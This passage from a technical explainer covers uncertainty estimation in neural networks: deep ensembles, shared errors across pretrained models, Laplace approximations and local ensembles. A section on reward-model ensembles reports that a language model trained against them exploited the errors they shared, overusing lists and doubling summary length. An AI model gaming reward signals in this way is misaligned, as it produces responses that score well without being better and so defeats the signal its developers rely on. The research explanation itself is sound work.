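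The proof no longer applies once the network is nonlinear, as Osband and colleagues acknowledge. He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, recover the result for infinitely wide networks trained with squared error, because under suitable scaling such networks behave like linear models around their initial weights. Two functions, called kernels, describe these networks. K(x, x′) is the covariance between the initial outputs at inputs x and x′, and the neural tangent kernel Θ(x, x′) describes how a training step on x′ changes the output at x. Standard training would produce posterior samples only if K and Θ were proportional, which they generally are not. The initial outputs vary according to K, which is only the last layer's contribution to Θ, while training adjusts all the layers.

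He et al. supply the missing randomness by adding a fixed random function to each network. They compute it from the network's initial gradients and a fresh draw of weights for all layers but the last. In the infinite-width limit, each trained copy is then an exact sample from a Bayesian posterior whose prior has covariance Θ. The average prediction is the same as for a standard deep ensemble, but the variance is at least as large everywhere, so the standard ensemble is overconfident or at best correct relative to this prior.

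The benefit in finite networks varied between datasets. He et al. trained ensembles on handwritten digits and tested them on digits mixed with letters, counting every answer on a letter as an error. Among predictions made with at least 60 per cent confidence, their ensembles had over 15 per cent lower error than the alternatives, but made about 0.2 per cent more errors on digits alone. When they trained on CIFAR-10 photographs and tested on a mixture with street-view house numbers, their ensembles did not clearly differ from the alternatives. They also had to tune the scale of the classification targets relative to the random functions, which affected the trade-off between performance on familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

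Treating the spread among copies of a real network as a posterior requires a defensible prior, a training procedure anchored to that prior, and a network wide enough to behave almost linearly. The width requirement is restrictive because the internal features of such wide networks barely change during training, whereas many practical networks depend on learning new features.

### Copies that converge on the same hedge

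Copies can disagree too little even when training works perfectly. Young proves this for networks that receive a small dataset as part of their input and have trained on many such datasets. These include meta-trained predictors, which train on many related tasks, and in-context predictors, which learn a new task from examples in their input.

In Young's example, each task has a hidden coin flip, J. The network sees 12 random labels from one region, none of which depends on J. It must then predict a label from another region, and that label matches J with probability 0.9. Someone who knew J would give the label "1" a probability of 0.9 if J were 1 and 0.1 if J were 0. The network can't know J, so over many tasks only a prediction of 0.5 minimizes the classification loss.

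Every well-trained copy therefore outputs 0.5. Because the copies agree, their mutual information I is zero, as in the earlier cat-and-dog example. An ensemble that sampled the possible values of J would be split between 0.9 and 0.1, and I would be 0.53 bits. That is the true epistemic uncertainty, because learning J would reduce the uncertainty about the label by this amount. In Young's experiment with ensembles of eight small networks, I fell from 0.231 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) after 10 training steps to 0.00035 nats after 30,000, while the true value stayed at 0.368 nats, or 0.53 bits.

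The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The networks can represent the ideal prediction, and no other prediction has an equally low average loss over the tasks.
- With enough training, every seed gets arbitrarily close to that ideal.
- The measure of spread is bounded and continuous, and it is zero when all copies agree.

The conclusion follows almost immediately, because if copies approach the same function, their disagreement must shrink toward zero. But the first assumption limits where the theorem applies. In Young's experiment, the network was trained on labels from the second region in millions of other tasks, so the loss determined what it should output there. A deep ensemble's single training dataset may have no examples near the input in question. The ensemble's loss can then have many minima that give different predictions for that input, as in the two-weight model, and the theorem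 does not apply.

The collapsed ensemble's prediction of 0.5 is also correct given the data available to the network, so it gives the right total uncertainty. But the usual decomposition would wrongly attribute all of that uncertainty to randomness in the outcome.

### Does the spread shrink as networks grow?

Averaging can also hide disagreement in ordinary deep ensembles. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, takes several ensembles and treats the average prediction of each as if it came from a single model. If individual copies have variance v, averages of M copies have variance v/M. As M grows, the disagreement between the averages disappears, although the copies inside each ensemble disagree as much as before.

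Kirsch showed the effect with 24 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, first treating them as 24 separate models and then grouping them into 12 pairs, 8 triples and so on up to two groups of 12. As the groups grew, they disagreed less on photographs of house numbers, which were not in their training data, and their disagreement became slightly less useful for telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs.

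A wide network's output sums the contributions of many units, so differences between seeds may average out before they reach the output. Kirsch tested this conjecture on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with ensembles of ten networks at each of several widths. The wider networks had about the same accuracy but disagreed less, both on digits and on pictures of clothing.

The spread remained useful even though the copies disagreed less. The gap in average spread between digits and clothing shrank, but the spread separated the two kinds of picture slightly better. Kirsch reports that Fellaji and Pennerath had earlier found that detection of unfamiliar inputs got markedly worse for similar networks trained on CIFAR-10, but not for those trained on MNIST. A fixed threshold on the spread could therefore fail as networks widen, even where the ranking of inputs remains useful.

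Kirsch also tried to recover the hidden disagreement from a single wide network. The method trained ten masks, each keeping a different subset of the weights while maintaining a low training loss. The ten resulting networks disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained networks of the original width. Kirsch says this is consistent with internal averaging but does not prove it. The training also rewarded differences between the masks, so it may have created some of the disagreement.

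A further argument for collapse looks mistaken. Kirsch suggests that infinitely wide networks all converge to the same function whatever their initial weights. In the limit that He and colleagues study, the final function is

f(x) = f₀(x) − Θ(x, X)Θ(X, X)⁻¹(f₀(X) − y),

where f₀ is the random initial function and X now stands for the set of training inputs. The kernel Θ becomes the same for every seed, but f₀ does not, so its randomness survives away from the training data. Width alone therefore need not remove the spread. The decrease that Kirsch measured is real, but its cause remains uncertain.

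### A test on graph neural networks

Some architectures produce little disagreement among copies even at ordinary sizes. Graph neural networks process data such as molecules and road maps, which consist of nodes joined by edges. The common message-passing kind repeatedly combines each node's information with that of its neighbours. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) tested standard ensembles of five such networks on eight datasets, with ten independent runs.

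The measure of gain was the factor by which an ensemble raised the probability assigned to the correct test outcomes. Earlier work in computer vision had reported gains of about 20 per cent over a single network. Ensembles of graph neural networks gained less than 1 per cent in classification and typically about 5 per cent in regression, where the target is a number. The largest gain was about 14 per cent, but it varied widely between runs.

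Most of the ensemble's gains on regression came from averaging the copies' predictions, which made them slightly more accurate, and little came from the disagreement between copies. When Vieira and colleagues kept the ensemble's average prediction but replaced its variance with that of one randomly chosen network, the result was almost as good as the full ensemble on two of the three regression datasets they examined this way.

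The copies computed nearly the same function in different ways, with different weights. When Vieira and colleagues averaged the weights of several copies into one network, that network generally performed worse than a single copy, as one would expect if similar units were in different positions in each copy.

Small spread among the copies would be harmless if the data determined their predictions. The data clearly did not do so when the task was to infer traffic speeds at unmeasured points on a road network. Vieira and colleagues compared several methods on this task by their typical error and by negative log-likelihood, which penalizes a method for assigning low probability to what actually happened. Lower is better for both.

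| Method | Negative log-likelihood | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Same bell curve at every point | 1.37 | 16.4 |
| Single graph network | 2.51 | 13.5 |
| Ensemble of five graph networks | 2.39 | 13.6 |
| Bayesian graph network | 1.32 | 13.4 |
| Gaussian process on the graph | 0.98 | 11.1 |

The ensemble predicted speeds more accurately than the constant bell curve but was so overconfident that it scored far worse on likelihood. The Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the measured points, did best. It suits this task particularly well because traffic speeds vary smoothly along roads and the points have no other informative features.

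Vieira and colleagues attribute the agreement to smoothing. Combining information from neighbours tends to make neighbouring predictions similar, and predictions at training nodes must match their labels, which limits how much copies can differ at the nodes in between. For example, if three nodes in a row have known values of 0 and 2 at the ends and a prediction z in the middle, the sum of squared differences along the edges is z² + (2 − z)², or 2(z − 1)² + 2. If the average of this sum over copies is at most ρ, the variance of z is at most (ρ − 2)/2, which is 0.25 for ρ = 2.5.

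Their theorem extends this to whole graphs. If the copies fit the training nodes exactly, their total variance is at most (ρ − E)/λ, where E is the smallest sum of squared differences possible when fitting the labels. The number λ is small when some nodes connect poorly to the training nodes, so the bound then allows more disagreement. The bound depends on an assumed smoothness budget ρ and doesn't account for how training chooses among the permitted solutions.

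Results from the Bayesian graph network suggest that training matters too. Among the image classifiers of Fort and colleagues, retraining produced more disagreement than sampling weights around a single solution. But on the road data, the Bayesian network, which samples in this way, gave better uncertainty estimates than retraining did, so retraining does not always give the more informative spread. The road comparison is imperfect because the Bayesian network had smaller hidden layers, and its advantage over the constant bell curve was within the variation between runs.

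### Errors that all copies share

Copies can agree because they share an architecture or because they share data. If the target at (1, 1) should be 2 but someone recorded it as 3, every copy of the two-weight model predicts 3 there. The agreement correctly indicates that the data determine the prediction, but the prediction is wrong. By contrast, when weight decay makes every copy predict 0 at (1, −1), the copies agree even though the data do not determine the prediction.

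The spread among the copies does not reflect the error they share, as in the oscillating-function task of Jiménez and colleagues. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the same point about models that judge other models' outputs. Disagreement among the judges reflects the part of the error specific to each judge, but not the part they share.

Pretraining is an especially important shared cause because so many systems start from an existing model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured its effect in reward models, which score a language model's responses by how much people are likely to prefer them. Developers use these scores to select responses or to train the language model further. Any error in a reward model can allow poor responses to get high scores, and exploiting such errors is known as reward hacking.

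The researchers pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion weights. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times on each of three tasks, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. A new pretraining seed changed both the initial weights and the sample of text the model saw. They compared ensembles of five models with different pretraining seeds to ensembles of five that shared a pretraining run and differed only in fine-tuning.

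Before comparing scores, the researchers had to remove differences between reward models that didn't reflect different preferences. For two of the tasks, the training data recorded only which of two responses to a prompt people preferred. Adding the same constant to both scores leaves the loss unchanged, so two reward models could score every response differently but have identical preferences. To prevent this, the researchers added a small penalty that pulled the sum of each pair's scores towards zero.

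All 25 models for a given task and size had similar accuracy on held-out data, but their choices differed. On two of the tasks, when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run agreed more and also overrated each other's choices. This gap between same-run and different-run models remained at the largest size.

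Ensembles of reward models that varied in pretraining did better on a summarization task than ensembles that varied only in fine-tuning. Eisenstein and colleagues used the largest reward models to select the best response from a batch, and a separate evaluator compared each selected summary with one from the original language model. The selected summary won 85.3 per cent of the time when a single reward model chose it, 87.3 per cent when the ensemble varied only in fine-tuning, and 90 per cent when the ensemble varied in pretraining. The evaluator had trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it may have shared some of their errors. With an evaluator that had no access to those data, varied pretraining still did better for summaries, but the ensembles did not differ significantly when choosing helpful answers in a dialogue.

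All the reward models shared some errors even though their pretraining varied. About 8 per cent of the responses in the dialogue data used lists, but after further training against the ensemble, the language model used them in roughly half of its answers. Summaries doubled in length, although the preferred summaries in the training data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. Training had pushed the language model towards unusual responses that all the reward models overrated, so these errors did not show up as disagreement.

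In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), two judges that differed only in their fine-tuning seed had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. By the paper's estimate, adding the second seed was worth only 0.11 of an independent judge. This is a single pair, so the exact figures may not generalize. Even so, ensembles whose members share a pretrained base are in use. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), for example, estimates uncertainty from ten reward models all built on Gemma-2B.

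*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) gives a formula that shows why a shared base can matter so much. Let q be the probability that a fine-tuned model errs on an input, given its base. If k models share a randomly chosen base and are fine-tuned independently, they all err with probability E[qᵏ], the average of qᵏ over possible bases. If each model has a separate base, the probability is only (E[q])ᵏ. Suppose q is 0.9 for half of all bases and 0.1 for the other half. Five models will then all err about 30 per cent of the time if they share a base, but only about 3 per cent of the time if their bases are separate. Fine-tuning the same base again does not generally remove the shared error.

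Models from different developers may also share errors. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a Gemma model and a Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that answered a benchmark question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of questions.

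These models differ in architecture and training data, so they are not strictly copies. They still share errors, which suggests that models can make the same mistakes despite changes much larger than a new seed.

### When to take spread and agreement at face value

If two copies fit the data equally well but predict different things at an input, the data do not determine the prediction there. This holds for any initial scale α, provided that training has finished. Suppose we stop training the two-weight model when 90 per cent of the initial error at (1, 1) has gone. With α = 1, the predictions there still have a standard deviation of 0.14, although the data determine the answer. A fully trained ensemble with α = 0.1 has the same spread at (1, −1), where the data do not determine the answer. We can tell these cases apart by their training loss, but not by the size of the spread.

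Another check is to change the initial scale, α. In a linear model, doubling α doubles the standard deviation of every open prediction and doesn't affect the determined ones. A nonlinear network won't follow this rule exactly, because the initial scale also affects how it learns. But if the spread changes greatly while the fit stays the same, the size of the spread should not be read as a probability.

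That reading requires either a stated prior with anchored training, under the conditions described above, or a comparison with actual errors. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues, 2026) used held-out cases to rescale the uncertainty of networks that replace engineering simulations. On a car aerodynamics dataset, the rescaled intervals contained close to the intended share of outcomes for new cases of the same kind, but the correction may fail for unfamiliar designs. Ensemble disagreement doesn't directly compare new cases with the training inputs, so Tangsali and colleagues recommend testing it on cases deliberately chosen to differ from the training data.

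Agreement is harder to interpret because it depends on which alternatives the ensemble could have found. In a linear model, checking whether Px is zero covers every solution at once, but no comparable check exists for neural networks in general. A claim that the data determine a prediction is more credible if copies trained with different initial scales, weight decay and architectures still agree. For a fine-tuned model, the pretraining run should vary too, because agreement among copies that share a base model can at most show what the fine-tuning data determine given that base.

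The number of copies also matters. If a fraction q of training runs would give a different answer, the probability that M runs all miss it is (1 − q)ᴹ. When five copies agree, up to 45 per cent of runs could still disagree, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. With fifty copies, this upper limit falls to about 6 per cent. Both limits cover only solutions that the training procedure can reach.

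## How can perturbing one network reveal what its data left open?

Perturbing a large trained network takes much less compute than retraining it fifty times. Some methods don't even need to build the perturbed copies. They use the curvature of the training loss to work out how far the weights could move without worsening the fit, then calculate how much those moves would change a prediction.

### Counting the weights that the data determine

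At the end of training, a small step d in the weights raises the loss by about ½dᵀHd, where H is the Hessian. If d has a component cⱼ along each of H's perpendicular unit eigenvectors ξⱼ, this rise equals ½Σⱼ λⱼcⱼ², where the eigenvalue λⱼ is the curvature along ξⱼ. To this approximation, the loss is flat along any eigenvector whose eigenvalue is zero.

To connect curvature with probability, suppose outcomes in the two-weight model have noise of variance 1. The loss is then the negative log-probability of the target, or ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)² plus a constant. This is half the squared error used earlier, so the curvature eigenvalues are also halved, to 2 along (1, 1) and 0 along (1, −1).

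In real networks, many eigenvalues are small but not zero, so we need a standard to compare them with. MacKay (1992), in *Bayesian Interpolation*, uses the precision of a prior, which is one divided by its variance. A prior with precision a expects each weight to lie within about 1/√a of zero. It adds a to the curvature in every direction, so the data supply a fraction λⱼ/(λⱼ + a) of the total. Adding these fractions gives the effective number of well-determined parameters:

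γ = Σⱼ λⱼ/(λⱼ + a).

With a = 0.1, the two-weight model has γ = 2/2.1 + 0/0.1 = 0.95, so the data determine about one parameter out of two. They determine the sum w₁ + w₂ well, but not either weight individually.

The count of well-determined parameters also measures how much noise a model fits. MacKay shows that each well-determined parameter typically fits one unit of noise in the data. The prior alone sets the poorly determined parameters, so they fit none. A model with thousands of weights may therefore overfit no more than a much smaller one. The count relies on a quadratic approximation of the loss, which a newer measure, the local learning coefficient, avoids.

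### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation uses the same curvatures to define a Gaussian distribution over weights, centred on the trained weights. Its covariance is (H + aI)⁻¹, so it is narrow in directions of high curvature and wide in flat ones. Weight decay already acts as a prior, so a separate one isn't needed. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026) treats the weights found with weight decay as the peak of the posterior.

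The next step is to translate uncertainty about weights into uncertainty about a prediction. Let g be the gradient of the prediction at a new input with respect to the weights. For small steps, the prediction changes by about gᵀd, so its variance is

gᵀ(H + aI)⁻¹g = Σⱼ (ξⱼ·g)²/(λⱼ + a).

In the two-weight model, g is the input x. The inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) both have squared length 2. The first lies along the steep direction, so its variance is 2/(2 + a), and the second lies along the flat direction, so its variance is 2/a.

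| Prior precision a | Well-determined parameters γ | Variance at (1, 1) | Variance at (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 20 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2 |

Raising a from 0.1 to 1 cuts the variance at (1, −1) from 20 to 2, although the data have not changed. The prior determines the variance along a direction the data don't constrain, just as the scale of the initial weights determines the spread of a deep ensemble. The variance at (1, 1) changes much less because most of the curvature in that direction comes from the data.

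MacKay infers a from the data instead of choosing it. The most probable value satisfies a = γ/Σwᵢ², where the wᵢ are the fitted weights and γ is the effective number of well-determined ones. This matches the prior's variance to the typical squared size of the well-determined weights. In the two-weight model, it gives a = 2/3 and a variance of 3 at (1, −1). But the training example constrains only w₁ + w₂, so the method estimates the likely size of w₁ − w₂ from the size of that sum. This is reasonable only if the same prior scale suits both directions.

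The error bars also assume that the model is right. When MacKay fitted a smooth curve built from 60 fixed functions, the error bars widened where data were sparse, but not near a data point that lay far from the curve. The model did not allow sharp jumps, so the calculation treated that point as an improbable outlier.

The main obstacle for large networks is the size of the Hessian, which has a trillion entries for a network with a million weights. In *Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, Sharma, Azizan and Pavone (2021) replace the Hessian with the Fisher information, which has no negative eigenvalues, and keep only the largest eigenvalues and their eigenvectors. Dropping the rest can only increase the estimated uncertainty, because it treats weakly constrained directions as if the data didn't constrain them at all. They also point out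 that M training examples with d outputs each can constrain at most Md directions, so a network with more weights than that must have directions whose width depends only on the prior.

### Local ensembles

Madras, Atwood and D'Amour (2019), in *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles*, use only the flat directions. They order the eigenvectors of the Hessian from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, set aside the first m as well constrained, and treat the remaining directions as flat. A local ensemble consists of the networks one can reach by small random steps in those directions. The score for a new input x is the length of the part of its prediction gradient that lies in them:

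Eₘ(x) = ‖Uᵀg(x)‖,

where the columns of U are the flat eigenvectors. A high score means that some small change to the weights would noticeably alter this prediction while barely affecting the training loss.

The score is proportional to the spread of predictions in the local ensemble, as a short proof shows. Draw a random step with mean zero and variance ε in every direction, and keep only its flat part, d. The covariance of d is εUUᵀ. For small steps the prediction changes by gᵀd, and the variance of this change is

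gᵀ(εUUᵀ)g = ε‖Uᵀg‖² = εEₘ².

The standard deviation is therefore √ε times the score. The method does not determine ε, so the score can rank inputs but cannot give an error bar.

In the two-weight model with m = 1, the score is 0 at (1, 1), 0.71 at (1, 0) and 1.41 at (1, −1). These scores equal ‖Px‖, which sets the spread among retrained copies in the linear formula. So in a linear model with random initial weights of equal scale, the score from one network ranks inputs in the same order as the spread of a large deep ensemble. In a neural network the match is approximate, because the gradients and the curvature change as the weights move.

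Madras and colleagues argue that the Laplace approximation breaks down when predictions are underdetermined, because its terms contain 1/λⱼ and grow without limit as λⱼ approaches zero. That is true without a prior, but a prior precision a keeps every term finite. The two methods are then closely related. Since 1/(λ + a) equals (1/a)(1 − λ/(λ + a)), the Laplace variance is

(1/a)[‖g‖² − Σⱼ (λⱼ/(λⱼ + a))(ξⱼ·g)²].

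MacKay's count sums the factors λⱼ/(λⱼ + a). If we round the first m of them up to 1 and the rest down to 0, the bracket becomes Eₘ². A local ensemble therefore replaces the gradual weighting of directions with a sharp cutoff, and its user must choose m instead of a.

#### Computing the score

A large network may have millions of flat directions, which would be impractical to find one by one. Madras and colleagues find the steep ones instead and subtract them:

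1. Start from a random vector, multiply it by the Hessian, and remove any overlap with earlier vectors. Repeat this about m times. Software can multiply a vector by the Hessian without ever building the matrix.
2. Use the resulting vectors to estimate the m eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. This procedure is the Lanczos iteration.
3. For each new input, compute the prediction gradient g.
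4. Subtract from g its components along the m eigenvectors. The length of what remains is the score.

The first two steps need to run only once for each trained network. One run is also enough to compare many cutoffs, because a smaller m uses the first m of the same eigenvectors. Memory is the tighter constraint, since storing 3,000 eigenvectors for a network with a million weights takes about 12 gigabytes at 32-bit precision.

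If m is too small, the directions treated as flat include some that the data constrain, and the score is too high. If m is too large, the calculation discards directions that the data leave open and misses some underdetermined predictions. The best cutoff is the smallest m beyond which the training loss is nearly flat, but Madras and colleagues give no general rule for finding it, and memory limits influenced their own choices of m.

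Dawid, Huembeli and colleagues (2021), in *Hessian-based toolbox for reliable and interpretable machine learning in physics*, studied a network with roughly a thousand weights that classified phases of a quantum system. They chose the smallest m at which the scores of all test inputs began to settle, which was 12. When they scrambled the components of some test inputs, every scrambled input received a higher extrapolation score, whereas a measure based on the network's own loss missed some of them. A settled score means only that the next few eigenvectors contribute little to these particular gradients. The remaining directions may not be flat, so it would be safer to also take steps in them and measure the training loss.

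#### Comparison with retrained networks

Madras and colleagues tested the method on four small datasets of numerical records. For each dataset, they trained 20 copies of a network with different seeds. For each test input, they averaged its score over the 20 networks and compared this average with the standard deviation of the networks' predictions.

| Dataset | Correlation between average score and spread |
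|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 0.76 |
| Diabetes | 0.50 |
| Abalone | 0.76 |
| Wine quality | 0.87 |

The scores clearly contain information about how retrained networks disagree, but on the diabetes data the correlation is only 0.50, so a linear fit accounts for a quarter of the variation. Madras and colleagues suggest that those data are much noisier than the other datasets, because the networks' predictions varied about ten times as much on them.

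This test is easier than practical use, because a user with only one trained network would have one score per input, which is probably less reliable than an average over 20. The correlation also doesn't show by itself that the flat directions matter. An unusual input can have a large gradient in every direction, which would raise its score and might also increase disagreement between networks.

#### Blind spots

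In the next experiments, Madras and colleagues deliberately created blind spots, which are inputs for which the training data left the answer open. They judged the scores by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen blind-spot input scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

In the simplest case, small networks learned a noisy sine wave from inputs between −1 and 0 and between 1 and 2. The predictions of twenty retrained networks differed most below −1 and above 2, and less in the gap between 0 and 1. For one of the networks, the scores reached an AUC above 0.9 with only two eigenvectors removed and did best with ten removed.

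Madras and colleagues ran another experiment that closely resembles the two-weight model. They added features to the tabular datasets, and in the training data each new feature was a fixed combination of two existing ones. In some test records, they broke this relationship by drawing the new features independently. Each value was ordinary by itself, as the values 1 and −1 might be, but the combination was new. The scores detected these records better than three methods based on distance to the nearest training record, and moderate noise in the relationships worsened detection only slightly.

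Results on photographs of celebrities were much less consistent. Madras and colleagues picked a label to predict, such as "male", and a second attribute, such as eyeglasses. They trained only on photographs in which the two agreed, but the test set also contained photographs in which they differed. Besides the score defined above, they tried a version based on the gradient of the loss. Because the correct label is unknown for a new input, this version calculates a score for each possible label and takes the smallest.

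| Label and linked attribute | Score from loss | Score from prediction | Low confidence | Best distance method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male, eyeglasses | 0.770 | 0.364 | 0.738 | 0.589 |
| Male, hat | 0.684 | 0.544 | 0.677 | 0.578 |
| Attractive, eyeglasses | 0.454 | 0.519 | 0.461 | 0.521 |
| Attractive, hat | 0.456 | 0.582 | 0.433 | 0.547 |

Local ensembles come first in three of the four tasks if we count the better of their two versions in each. But neither version works on all four, and a user who doesn't know where the blind spot is cannot tell which one to trust. The loss version also gives results very close to those from the network's lack of confidence, which takes almost no computation to measure.

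The networks' errors suggest one reason for the difficulty. The networks misclassified between 90 and 98 per cent of the photographs in which the label and the attribute differed, so they had almost always learned to detect the attribute instead of the label. Detecting the label would have fit the training data equally well, but a network that does so may be far away in weight space. Retraining might well fail to produce such a network too, if training is always biased towards the attribute.

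The last experiment used the scores to choose new training examples. Madras and colleagues started with 20 labelled pictures of digits or clothing and repeatedly added the ten highest-scoring pictures from a random pool of 500. This reduced errors faster than adding ten random pictures, and the advantage grew in later rounds. The experiment compared the scores only with random choice, so it doesn't show whether scores that take less computation would have done as well.

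### Copies from late training and from dropout

SWAG, short for stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian, is one of two popular methods that generate perturbed networks without computing any curvature. It continues training at a fairly high step size, records the weights as they change, fits a bell curve to them, and samples perturbed networks from that curve. The method assumes that the random movement of late training visits plausible weights roughly in proportion to how plausible they are.

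The two-weight model shows how that assumption can fail. Every training step moves the weights along (1, 1), because the gradient always lies in that direction. If noise in the targets keeps the weights moving, the recorded weights vary only along (1, 1), which the data determine, and never along (1, −1), which the data leave open. Weight decay would not help, since it pulls w₁ − w₂ towards zero. Gradients in real networks are more varied, but the movement of the weights still depends on the step size and training noise as well as the shape of the loss.

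Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani proposed as an approximation to Bayesian inference, switches off a random set of units for each prediction and scales up the outputs of the rest to compensate. Repeating the prediction many times gives a spread of outputs. The method assumes that the reduced networks are a fair sample of the networks that the data allow.

If each product in the two-weight model has a 50 per cent chance of being switched off and is doubled otherwise, the variance of the output is w₁²x₁² + w₂²x₂². With weights (1, 1), this is 2 at both (1, 1) and (1, −1), so the variance doesn't distinguish the prediction that the data determines from the one it leaves open. Half of the time, dropout also breaks the fit to the training example, giving an output of 0 or 4 instead of 2. Training with dropout makes a large network more tolerant of missing units, but anyone using the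 spread to find open predictions should first check that the network still fits the data when units are dropped.

### From spread in the weights to spread in the function

A wide distribution over weights does not by itself show that any prediction is uncertain. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) gives an example in which unlimited data completely determine the function but leave the weights uncertain.

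The example is a ReLU network with one hidden layer and more units than it needs. Suppose one unit is enough to compute some part of the function. Two units can together compute the same part if one has all of the original unit's weights multiplied by √c and the other has them multiplied by √(1 − c), for any c between 0 and 1. A unit's contribution to the output scales with the product of its incoming and outgoing weights, so the two units contribute fractions c and 1 − c of the original, which sum to the whole.

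Weight decay doesn't determine c, because the squares of the weights also add up to the same total for every split. When a single ReLU unit is rescaled, by contrast, weight decay favours one balanced solution. Rügamer derives how c varies under the posterior in the limit of unlimited data. For a network with five inputs and two units in the split, c has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.19.

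Rügamer checked the theory by generating data from a network with five hidden units and fitting networks with 5, 10, 20 and 40 hidden units to between 64 and 16,384 examples. In the five-unit networks, predictions converged on the true function as the data grew, but the total variance of the weights across runs stayed constant. That variance vanished within any one ordering of the units, so it came entirely from differences in ordering between runs. In the wider networks, the measured splits closely followed the predicted distribution.

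Multiplying by the prediction gradient g removes this misleading variation. Changing c never changes the output, so g has no component in that direction, and the direction adds nothing to the Laplace variance gᵀ(H + aI)⁻¹g or the local-ensemble score. A researcher who looked only at the variances of individual weights would still count all of this variation.

The difference affected elastic weight consolidation, which estimates how important each weight is after a network has learned one task, then penalizes changes to the important ones while the network learns another. In a network with 20 hidden units when five would have been enough, the standard estimate inflated the importance of groups of redundant units about sevenfold. Correcting for the redundancy lowered the typical error on the second task by about 0.125.

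In another test, a 40-unit network received more data over several rounds. The spread of its weights barely changed, but a measure based on the function it computed had fallen below the chosen threshold by the fifth round. Waiting for the weights to settle would have meant collecting data unnecessarily. Both tests are small demonstrations, and the exact theory covers only networks with one hidden layer, but deeper networks also contain units that can split a computation between them.

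### One basin, small steps and the scale of the weights

All curvature methods describe the region around one trained network, so they can miss distant solutions that fit the data equally well. Suppose the earlier one-weight model, which outputs (1 − x)w² + xw, is trained on 100 observations at x = 0 that average 1, with noise of variance 1. At w = 1, the curvature is 400, so the Laplace approximation gives the prediction at x = 1 a standard deviation of 0.05. There is no flat direction, and with m = 1 the local-ensemble score is zero at every input. Yet half of all retrained copies end at w = −1 and predict −1 at x = 1.

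Fort and colleagues found the same pattern in image classifiers. Madras and colleagues accordingly do not present local ensembles as a full replacement for retraining. More careful sampling around one solution may not help either. Rügamer proves that a common class of sampling methods, if it takes small enough steps, almost never moves from one ordering of the units to another. Missing a reordering does no harm because the predictions stay the same, but the small steps could also keep the sampler from reaching a basin with different predictions.

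Even within one basin, a direction may be flat only for small steps. For example, a single unit v·ReLU(ux) trained to output 1 at x = 1 has solutions along the curve uv = 1. At u = v = 1, the flat direction is (1, −1). Increasing u by t and decreasing v by t gives the output (1 + t)(1 − t) = 1 − t². The fit is still good at t = 0.1, where the output is 0.99, but at t = 1 the output falls to 0.

A Laplace approximation with a = 0.1 has a standard deviation of 3.2 along this direction, so most networks drawn from it would no longer fit the training example. Their disagreement would not show that the data left the answer open. The linear formula avoids this problem because the gradient at x = 1 has no component along (1, −1), but it does so by ignoring how the real network behaves away from its trained weights. Researchers who draw actual networks should therefore measure each one's training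 loss and discard those that fit much worse than the original.

The results also depend on the units we use for the weights. Suppose a linear model has two weights attached to inputs that are always zero in training, so the data contain no information about either weight. If we write the second weight as 10v and adjust v instead, the model can compute exactly the same functions, but the gradient with respect to v is ten times as large as the gradient with respect to the weight. For a test input that uses only the second weight, the local-ensemble score also becomes ten times as large. The Laplace variance becomes a hundred times as large if v has the same prior precision the weight had.

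Rescaling a unit in a ReLU network gives the same freedom. With a = 1, MacKay's count for the unit above is 0.67 when u = v = 1 and 0.99 when u = 0.1 and v = 10, although both settings give the same function. MacKay first expresses the weights in coordinates where the prior is equally wide in every direction, which makes the count well defined for a given prior. The choice of prior still needs to be justified.

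### Curvature in fine-tuned language models

Researchers have recently adapted curvature methods to language models with billions of weights by restricting them to the small set of weights trained in low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune large models. LoRA keeps each original weight matrix W₀ fixed, adds to it the product BA of two thin matrices, and trains only A and B. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, this reduces the number of trainable weights from about 17 million to 65,536.

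Yang and colleagues introduced Laplace-LoRA in 2024. According to *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), the method leaves ordinary fine-tuning unchanged and works on the resulting model. It calculates the covariance (F + aI)⁻¹, where F is the Fisher information of the LoRA weights, and uses gradients to turn this into a distribution over the model's output scores. It then averages over draws from that distribution to get the final probabilities.

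The Fisher information matrix for a layer with just 65,536 weights would have more than four billion entries, and a model has many such layers. The method therefore treats each layer separately, which ignores connections between layers, and approximates each layer's matrix by combining two smaller ones, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs (*Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models*, 2026). According to *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025), these smaller matrices still had to be compressed, and the method is computationally demanding to use because it must also compute gradients whenever the model answers a query.

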